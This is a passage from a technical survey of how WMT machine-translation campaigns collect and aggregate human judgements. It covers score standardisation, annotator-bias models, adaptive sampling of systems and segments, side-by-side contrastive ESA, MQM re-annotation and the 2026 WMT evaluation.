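The choice of baseline had a larger effect. A mid-ranking system, which won 35% of its comparisons and lost 35%, gave results almost as good as TrueSkill's. A weak baseline that lost 69% of its comparisons could not separate the other systems because most of them beat it. The advantage of using a single baseline is that a system added late has to be compared only with that baseline. But the model estimates the abilities of systems, not the quality of individual translations.

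### When standardising distorts the ranking

Standardising is unfair when some judges receive better translations than others. Knowles (2021) gives a small example in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*. If a judge's four scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a 50 standardises to 0. If the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, it standardises to +0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, to −0.39. A translation therefore gets a higher standardised score when the judge's other translations are worse. Bojar and colleagues had found the same fault in the old rankings.

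Until 2018 this did little harm, because almost every task contained translations from every system. In 2019 WMT began showing judges whole documents, each translated by a single system, so a task of 100 segments could no longer include every system. In that year's English-to-Lithuanian evaluation, one system appeared in 51 tasks but shared only 23 to 31 of them with each of the others.

Knowles recalculated the rankings from 2018 to 2020 as if judges had never scored the human translations. If standardising removed only differences between judges, the order of the machine systems would stay the same. The statistical groups of systems changed in one of 21 rankings where judges had seen isolated sentences, and in 12 of 25 where they had seen documents. Removing the best or the worst system changed the groups in 10 of the 25 document-based rankings.

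Knowles took the scores from the 2020 English-to-German task and divided those of the human translations by numbers from 1.25 to 10, leaving the machines' scores unchanged. The system AFRL, which had been slightly ahead of PROMT_NMT, moved significantly ahead when the divisor was 1.25 or 1.5 and fell significantly behind when it was 2.

Most of the changes were small, such as two neighbouring groups merging. They matter more for testing automatic metrics, because WMT correlated the metrics with the standardised averages rather than with the groups.

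Like the personal cut-offs, a bias model needs translations that several judges have scored. WMT collected some in 2022, when judges for six language pairs all scored the same set of up to 100 segments. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, recommend calculating each judge's mean and standard deviation from such a set, so that any differences come from the judges rather than the translations. They also warn against standardising each task separately, as WMT sometimes did, because the same score from the same judge could then have different standardised values in different tasks.

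A shared set adds little work if a few judges do most of the scoring. For English to Chinese, eight judges each scored the 100 shared segments and then a median of 3,600 others. For English to Japanese, 17 judges scored a median of 800 others, so the shared set took up a much larger part of their time.

Judges also differed on the shared sets in ways that standardising cannot fix. The median Spearman correlation between pairs of English-to-Japanese judges scoring the same segments was 0.25, and for one pair it was −0.10. Standardising doesn't change the order of a judge's scores, so it cannot raise these correlations. Some judges used the whole scale, while others kept to the tick marks on the slider.

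One judge gave all 100 segments a score between 83 and 87. The standard deviation of those scores is about 0.8, so moving the slider by one point changes the standardised score by 1.3. A judge whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 would have to move it 26 points for the same effect. Standardising thus treats small, accidental movements of the slider as strong opinions. A model with a bias and a precision for each judge instead gives too much weight to judges who barely vary their scores. In the 2021 crowd data described earlier, true quality varied by about 14 points and a typical worker's noise was 26. After correction for bias, a judge who gave every translation an 85 would therefore miss the true quality by only 14 points, and would get more than three times a typical worker's weight. Damaged control items would expose such a judge, and so would a separate scale for each judge,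 as in the factor-graph model of the previous section.

Riley and colleagues found that assigning work carefully makes most of the correction unnecessary. In their simulations, having one judge rate all the systems' translations of a document about doubled the stability of the English-to-German rankings compared with unrestricted assignment. Standardising helped most when the work was badly distributed, and they recommend it only weakly.

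WMT has moved in the same direction. From 2022 the organisers tried to have judges score every system on the same segments. In 2025 Kocmi and colleagues used professional judges and the shared control task described earlier, instead of filtering crowd workers.

### Disagreement as information

All these methods assume that each translation has one true quality, which judges measure with error. Cohn and Specia (2013), in *Modelling Annotator Bias with Multi-task Gaussian Processes*, reject this assumption. They argue that people's linguistic backgrounds can produce several "equally valid" truths about the same sentence. For example, some judges care more about grammar than word choice, which a constant bias cannot represent.

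Cohn and Specia therefore predict a separate score for every judge. Like Simpson and Gurevych, they use a Gaussian process, and they add a term that links the judges. The covariance between two scores is the similarity of the two texts, multiplied by 1 + a if the same judge gave both scores. They estimate a from the data. If a is 0, all judges share one opinion, and if a is very large, one judge's scores are almost no help in predicting another's.

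They tried the method on two sets of English-to-Spanish translations, describing each text by 17 simple features such as its length. In the first set, three professional translators had estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how much editing each of 2,254 translations needed. In the second, eight people had edited translations while a program timed them, and the model predicted the logarithm of the seconds per word. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predictions for individual judges.

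| Model | Editing effort | Editing time |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average | 0.854 | 0.560 |
| One model for all judges | 0.725 | 0.583 |
| One model, with a noise level for each judge | 0.705 | 0.493 |
| A separate model for each judge | 0.706 | 0.509 |
| Linked models | 0.697 | 0.482 |

The linked models did best on both sets, but a single shared opinion with a different noise level for each judge came close. For editing effort, the program learned an a of 0.01, which means that the three translators' underlying opinions correlated at 0.99, so these data support one shared truth better than several. For editing time, the program kept the judges largely separate, but people who type at different speeds may still agree about quality. The test was also weak for the paper's own claim, since features such as sentence length cannot capture a judge's dislike of a particular phrase, and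 any such preference is treated as noise.

Linking the judges considerably reduced the data needed. Trained on 500 translations with one score each, the linked model reached an error of 0.708, close to its error with about eleven times as many scores. It did much worse when the 500 scores came from fewer translations with several scores each.

Knowles and Lo give a practical reason to preserve disagreement between judges. Wording that is ideal in one dialect may be an error in another, so organisers who keep only judges who agree with one another could remove the speakers of one dialect.

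A model built on this view would predict a separate score for each judge or group of judges, each with its own uncertainty. If readers in Lisbon give a Portuguese translation about 90 and readers in São Paulo give it about 60, a publisher can see from the two scores where the text is ready to use. For the scores of 70, 72 and 20, the model would report that two judges put the translation near 71 and one near 20, and that the gap is too wide to be ordinary noise. A reader would at least know to look again, but couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether the third judge has a different taste or has found a missing negation.

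## Choosing what to judge and showing translations side by side

Organisers can weight and standardise the judgements they have already paid for. They can also get more from the same budget by choosing which translations the judges see and what appears next to them.

### Pairing systems that are close

TrueSkill can choose its own comparisons. In the version that Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme adapted for WMT in 2014, the program first picks a system whose ability is still uncertain. It then draws an opponent at random, with a probability proportional to

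match quality = √(2β²/c²) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2c²), with c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

The symbols mean the same as in TrueSkill's updates, and EASL later used this formula for items.

Suppose system A has a mean of 0.6, B has 0.5 and C has −0.9, each with a variance of 0.05, and β² is 0.25. The match quality is 0.90 for A and B and 0.14 for A and C, so if B and C were A's only possible opponents, the program would choose B 87% of the time. A would beat C in about 97% of comparisons, so the result would give less than a fifth as much information as that of an even match.

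Sakaguchi and colleagues drew a heat map of the comparisons that TrueSkill chose among the 13 French-to-English systems of 2013. The comparisons clustered along the diagonal, between systems with neighbouring ranks.

This kind of selection also lowers kappa, because judges disagree most about close pairs.

### Judging the leading systems more often

When judges score each translation on its own, the program only has to choose which system to judge next. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, treat this as a bandit problem. Each system is like a slot machine, each judgement is like a pull of its arm, and the organisers want to identify the best systems with a limited number of judgements.

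In their simplest good method, judges first score every system on the same five segments. The program then ranks the systems by their average scores so far and randomly picks one to judge next, with probability proportional to 1/rank. A judge scores that system's translation of the next segment from a fixed list. With 15 systems, the top-ranked system gets 30% of the judgements, the second 15% and the last 2%, compared with 6.7% each under an equal split.

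The rule follows from how much the organisers care about mistakes on each system. Suppose a mistake about system m has weight ω_m, and every system's scores have the same variance σ². If system m receives n_m judgements, the weighted uncertainty is Σ ω_m σ²/n_m. For a fixed total number of judgements, this sum is smallest when n_m is proportional to √ω_m. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues set ω_m to 1/rank², which makes n_m proportional to 1/rank. If all systems mattered equally, an equal split would be best.

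The simulation used 290,000 WMT judgements from 37 campaigns between 2023 and 2025, which averaged 15 systems and 570 segments each. The measure was a version of Kendall's τ that weights each pair of systems by the product of their two ω values, averaged over budgets of different sizes. Equal allocation scored 0.924. Sampling by rank scored 0.951, as did a program that could look up the true ranking before each choice. Compared with equal allocation, sampling by rank reduced the weighted share of pairs in the wrong order by about a third.

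However, the weights favour the method. The measure penalises swapping the first and second systems 11,000 times as heavily as swapping the fourteenth and fifteenth, so errors in the lower half of the table, where the method saves its judgements, barely affect the score. The true ranking also came from the same judgements that the program was sampling, so every method is right by definition when it uses the full budget, and an error shared by the judges never counts against any method.

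Sampling by rank wastes judgements if the leader is far ahead, because a system that is certain to win doesn't need a more precise estimate. A second method calculates how much one more judgement of each system would raise the probability that the current order is correct, and picks the system with the largest gain. It scored 0.950, no better than the simple rule, but it automatically gives a system entered late more judgements until its position is clear.

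### Choosing the segments

Some segments reveal more than others. If all systems translate a sentence the same way, judging it says nothing about their order.

Belén Saldías Fuentes and colleagues showed in 2022 how to estimate a system's score on a whole test set from a sample. They drew segments from different groups, such as documents, in proportion to each group's size, and corrected the result with an automatic metric. Suppose the judges' average on the sample is 74, and the metric's average is 80 on the sample but 84 on the whole test set. The sample was harder than the test set as a whole, so a full correction would add the 4-point difference and raise the estimate to 78. These techniques reduced the average error by up to 20% compared with random sampling.

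In 2025, Zouhar and colleagues chose which segments to evaluate before any judging began. They preferred segments where the systems' translations differed from one another or where metric scores varied widely across systems, and this worked better than random sampling. Kocmi and colleagues also selected for difficulty when they built the WMT25 test set.

Both uses of metrics carry a metric's blind spots into the human evaluation. If a metric gives about the same score to the translations "advised the patient to stop taking the medicine" and "advised the patient to take the medicine", the segment looks uninformative and judges may never see it. An average over the selected segments also shows only which system does better on hard text, not typical quality.

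Selecting segments and selecting systems can interfere with each other. Suppose judges take the hardest segments first. System A gets 50 on a hard segment and 80 on an easier one, an average of 65. System B has been judged only on the hard segment, where it got 60. A has the higher average, although B did better on the only segment judged for both.

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues correct for this with an additive model:

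score = quality of the system + difficulty of the segment + noise

They fit the model by least squares, predict the missing scores and average every system's scores over the same segments. In the example, the easier segment is worth 30 points more, so the model predicts 90 for B there. B's average becomes 75, ten points above A's. The table shows the weighted τ for three ways of running a campaign. The researchers used the average scores of an automatic metric to measure difficulty.

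| Order of segments | Equal allocation | Sampling by rank, plain averages | Sampling by rank, additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Easiest first | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| Hardest first | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| Hardest first, allowing for judging time | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.962 |

Equal allocation needs only one column because the additive model and the plain average agree when every system has scores on the same segments. Plain averages also work under adaptive sampling if the segments are in random order, but the model matters when the order is systematic. Even then, the gain from choosing hard segments is small unless the program also accounts for how long each one takes to judge.

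### One rating each for more segments

With a fixed budget, organisers must decide between judging more segments once and judging fewer segments several times. If a system's translations vary with standard deviation σ_a and judges add noise σ_obs, then N judgements spread over segments with k ratings each give an average with variance

(k × σ_a² + σ_obs²) / N

The variance is smallest at k = 1. With the 2021 crowd figures of about 14 and 26 points, rating each translation twice instead of once raises it by 22% for the same total number of judgements.

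The 2024 study of stable rankings by Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, described in the previous section, gives the same advice for MQM. The ranking is more likely to repeat if professionals rate more documents once each, they share the work evenly, and the same professional rates every system's translation of a given document, which cancels differences in rater strictness and document difficulty.

This advice is bad for anyone who needs scores for single translations, because it leaves each translation with one judgement, whose reliability is about 0.2 under the settings used earlier. Adaptive sampling also makes the rule about documents harder to follow, because no judge sees the full set of translations when the program collects more judgements of the leading systems only.

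### Several translations on one screen

Showing translations of the same text side by side keeps part of that benefit, because the translations on one screen share a judge and a source. Contrastive ESA, described in the first section, combines such screens with scores on a fixed scale. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues tested it in two experiments, published in July 2026, on English-to-Japanese texts from WMT 2025. The 38 documents, with 97 segments in total, included news, social media posts with screenshots, and narrated videos.

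The first experiment tested the new instructions alone. Professional translators judged four systems one at a time, either with standard ESA or with cESA's written anchors, five-point steps and tutorial. With cESA, the average gap between two judges' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The judges marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8 and took 167 seconds instead of 151. The ranking did not become more stable (0.964 with ESA and 0.962 with cESA), although the paper's summary lists stability among the gains.

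The second experiment varied the number of translations on the screen from one to four. It compared ten systems, one of them a human translator, and the researchers repeated two translations to check whether judges agreed with themselves. A judge saw all 12 translations of a document in the same layout, for example on four screens of three. Two different sets of judges each did the whole evaluation.

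| Translations per screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Seconds per marked error | 40.5 | 42.2 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| Gap between two judges (points) | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Gap between one judge's two scores (points) | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Stability of the ranking | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.797 |

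Showing three translations per screen gave the best results on time, agreement between judges and stability, and the researchers recommend that number. When asked for the most translations they could handle at once, the judges answered 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which fits the recommendation.

Showing three translations per screen reduced the time by 31%, because judges read the source once for all three. But they also marked fewer errors per segment than when they saw one translation at a time, although the researchers had expected comparison to make them mark more. Per marked error, the time saved was 13%. For social media posts, three translations per screen saved no time (55.7 seconds against 55.4), though two and four did. The baseline of 77.8 seconds comes from cESA with one translation per screen, not standard ESA. The first experiment suggests that cESA's instructions add about 11% to the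 time, in which case the saving over standard ESA is nearer 24%.

The smaller gap between judges is the most convincing gain in quality, since the 99% confidence intervals for one and three translations per screen don't overlap. The evidence on stability is weaker. Showing two or four translations gave less stable rankings than showing one, and the narrow reported error margins come from resampling the same judges' scores, not from hiring new judges. Judges did not agree with themselves more when they saw three translations than when they saw one.

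A gap of 17 points is still large for a single translation. On cESA's scale, 60 means usable only after substantial revision, and 77 means in need of light proofreading. The ten systems' averages ranged from 64.5 to 83.2, so two judges typically disagreed about one translation by almost as much as the best system differed from the worst. If the gap is pure noise with a normal distribution, a single judge's score has a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with about 18 when each screen shows one translation. Side-by-side judging then needs 28% fewer judgements for the same precision, and each judgement also takes less time.

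The judges also mattered more than the layout. With the same cESA instructions and one translation per screen, the judges in the first experiment took more than twice as long per segment as those in the second, found nearly twice as many errors, and their scores differed by 13.4 points instead of 20.0. The two experiments did not use the same systems, but the difference fits what Popov and colleagues found about careful judges.

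#### Do neighbours change a score?

A translation may look worse beside a good one. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues compared the scores the same translation received when different judges saw it beside different neighbours. With three translations on the screen, a translation scored 0.6 points lower when its best neighbour was stronger and 1.4 points lower when its neighbours were stronger on average. With two or four on the screen, the effect was between 0.2 and 0.7 points. Similar neighbours and the translation's position on the screen had almost no effect.

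The researchers call these effects negligible because they are smaller than most differences between systems and because the program chose the neighbours at random. But the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart on screens of three. If a campaign sampled the leading systems more often and so showed them mainly beside one another, the neighbours would no longer be random and the leaders would lose more points than the rest.

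Scores for translations on the same screen of three also differed less (12.9 points on average) than scores for translations on different screens (17.8). The researchers see this as a sign that side-by-side viewing makes judges more consistent. It could also mean that judges pull the scores on a screen towards one another, which would hide real differences.

Showing three translations per screen instead of one raised the average score over the ten systems from 72.9 to 76.9. The human translation gained more than most and moved from fifth place to third, so scores from different layouts aren't interchangeable.

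### Marking errors in pairs

MQM can also be done side by side. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) compared three methods: ordinary MQM, MQM on two translations of the same text together, and choosing the better translation without marking errors. Judges agreed with each other more under both side-by-side methods than under ordinary MQM. When they marked two translations together, they were also more consistent in marking the same error in both. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues doubt that the method extends to more than two documents on a screen.

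### Marking errors twice

Side-by-side judging makes scores more consistent, but a judge can still overlook the missing "not" in translation C. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested having translations checked a second time. The judge, a professional translator, reviews a translation that already has error marks and may delete, change or add to them. The marks may come from the same judge, another judge or an automatic system, and the judge doesn't know which.

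The data were news texts from WMT 2023, with 16 systems for Chinese to English and 13 for English to German. The table shows what judges did with existing marks for Chinese to English. The English-to-German figures follow the same pattern.

| Source of the marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | New marks per 100 existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same judge | 10.9% | 7.8% | 81.3% | 30 |
| Another judge | 25.3% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 59 |
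| Automatic system | 28.7% | 23.3% | 48.0% | 174 |

Judges trusted their own marks most and the automatic ones least. When they reviewed their own marks, they added three new ones for every ten they had already made and deleted only one. So even professionals miss many errors on a first pass. Judges added far more to the automatic marks because the automatic systems had found so few errors; human judges marked 2.7 times as many in their first pass.

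Riley and colleagues tested whether judges accept marks uncritically by falsely marking one or two words of a translation as a major error, in places where none of three judges had marked anything. Judges left 13% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few judges were responsible for much of this. One English-to-German judge kept 79%, while the median judge for that language pair kept 14%. Planting false marks would be a good way to test judges before hiring them.

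The second look made judges agree more. For English to German, two judges who had each done one pass put a pair of translations in the same order (better, worse or tied) 57% of the time, compared with about 65% when both sets of marks had been through a second pass. For Chinese to English, agreement rose from about 53% to 57%. The comparison always used separate groups of judges, so the rise cannot come from judges copying each other's marks.

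Higher agreement does not prove accuracy, and two passes cost about twice as much as one. The paper compares a second look with a single pass, not with the average of two independent passes, which would cost the same. A second look handles missed errors better than averaging, however. If each judge has a 30% chance of noticing the reversed advice, two passes find it 51% of the time, provided the second judge keeps the first one's correct mark. The error then counts at its full penalty, whereas averaging two separate passes would usually halve that penalty.

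Starting from automatic marks costs less than starting from human marks. Judges who corrected automatic marks came closer to the twice-checked human marks than judges who started without any, in all but one comparison, which was a tie. They also took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. Riley and colleagues suggest starting from human marks for data used to test metrics.

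### Plain averages against latent quality

Better judging is supposed to make statistical models unnecessary, and Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues designed cESA so that the organisers could rank systems by a plain average. Their main argument for the average is that people can interpret it. An average of 77 on cESA's scale corresponds to a written description, while a TrueSkill mean of 0.32 can be interpreted only alongside the other systems' means. They also argue that earlier methods with several translations per screen needed a model to allow for the strength of each system's competitors. A score on a fixed scale doesn't depend on the competitors, apart from a small effect of the translations shown beside it.

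Averages compare systems fairly only if the systems' segments are equally hard to translate and their judges equally strict. Equal allocation achieves this, and random allocation achieves it approximately. Adaptive sampling gives the systems different segments, so an average can rank the wrong one first, as in the example of systems A and B. Zouhar, the first author of both 2026 papers, proposes the additive model for this case.

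The simulation supports only part of the objection to averages. When segments were in random order, averages did as well as the model, even though some systems were judged far more often than others. The simulation did not include judges whose standards change, a risk that Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge for most of their methods. As a campaign concentrates on the best systems, judges see better translations and may become stricter. Neither plain averages nor a model with only system and segment terms would correct for that.

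The additive model also partly addresses the complaint about interpretation. Its estimates stay on the 0 to 100 scale, and each is the average score a system would probably have received if judges had scored everything. Its weakness is that it assumes a segment is equally hard for all systems, which the 2026 WMT data contradict.

### The WMT evaluation of 2026

WMT (2026) announced that it would no longer use automatic metrics to decide which systems reach the judges, as it had in 2025 with AutoRank. Judges would now see all submissions except obviously broken ones, and dynamic sampling would keep the work affordable. WMT also decided not to publish a preliminary ranking from metrics. Judges would see three translations at a time, with the rest of the document in view.

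The WMT26 conference met in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' findings first in the programme, with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues confirm that the organisers used dynamic sampling during the judging, and Pearmut, the annotation tool WMT chose, includes this feature.

The organisers released the judgements, in which 383 judges marked 561,481 errors across 23 campaigns and 48 systems. One group of participants has analysed them independently. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of reference translations that a program chose from the output of several models, and that the organisers entered as a system called PseudoRef.

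Kanojia and colleagues report that judges scored the systems on overlapping but different sets of segments. PseudoRef had scores on 198 documents for English to Japanese but on only 25 for English to Simplified Chinese. Its average also varied with the segments, from 78.0 on those it shares with translations people made from scratch to 74.7 on those it shares with post-edited translations. Kanojia and colleagues therefore compared systems only on segments they shared. This makes the comparison fair without any modelling, but it discards the rest of the data.

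An additive model would also mispredict some of these scores. On spoken texts, PseudoRef scored 14.3 points below the human translators who worked from scratch, compared with 3.6 points below on all other texts. If judges had seen only its other texts, an additive model would have predicted an average of about 80 for the spoken ones, but the actual average was 69. A model that gave each system its own level for each type of text would avoid this error, but it would have more unknowns to estimate from the same judgements.

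Even a plain average depends on what is averaged. Kanojia and colleagues could not tell from the released data how the organisers combined the scores, so they tried two ways. Averaging over segments put PseudoRef thirteenth of 44 systems, with 75.8 points. Averaging within each document first, and then over documents, put it twentieth, with 67.4. Judges saw each spoken document as a single segment, whereas a software document could have up to 37, so spoken texts, PseudoRef's weakest, made up 20% of its segments but 66% of its documents. With document averaging, post-edited human translation rose from eighth place to second, and human translation from scratch stayed first.

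Sampling noise doesn't explain the change. When Kanojia and colleagues resampled the segments, PseudoRef ranked between eleventh and fifteenth in 95% of the samples. Organisers who use averages therefore still have to decide how much each kind of text counts, and readers can't interpret the ranking unless the organisers publish that decision.

Researchers who test automatic metrics avoid some of these problems by using only differences between scores. *Hy-MT3* describes the official segment-level test for the 2026 metrics task, which takes pairs of translations from the same screen and correlates the metric's score differences with the judges'. Both translations in a pair have the same source and judge, so the difficulty of the text and the judge's strictness cancel out. The test uses the size of each difference, which the old rankings did not record. But like the rankings, it cannot show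 whether a metric gives low scores when every translation on a screen is bad.
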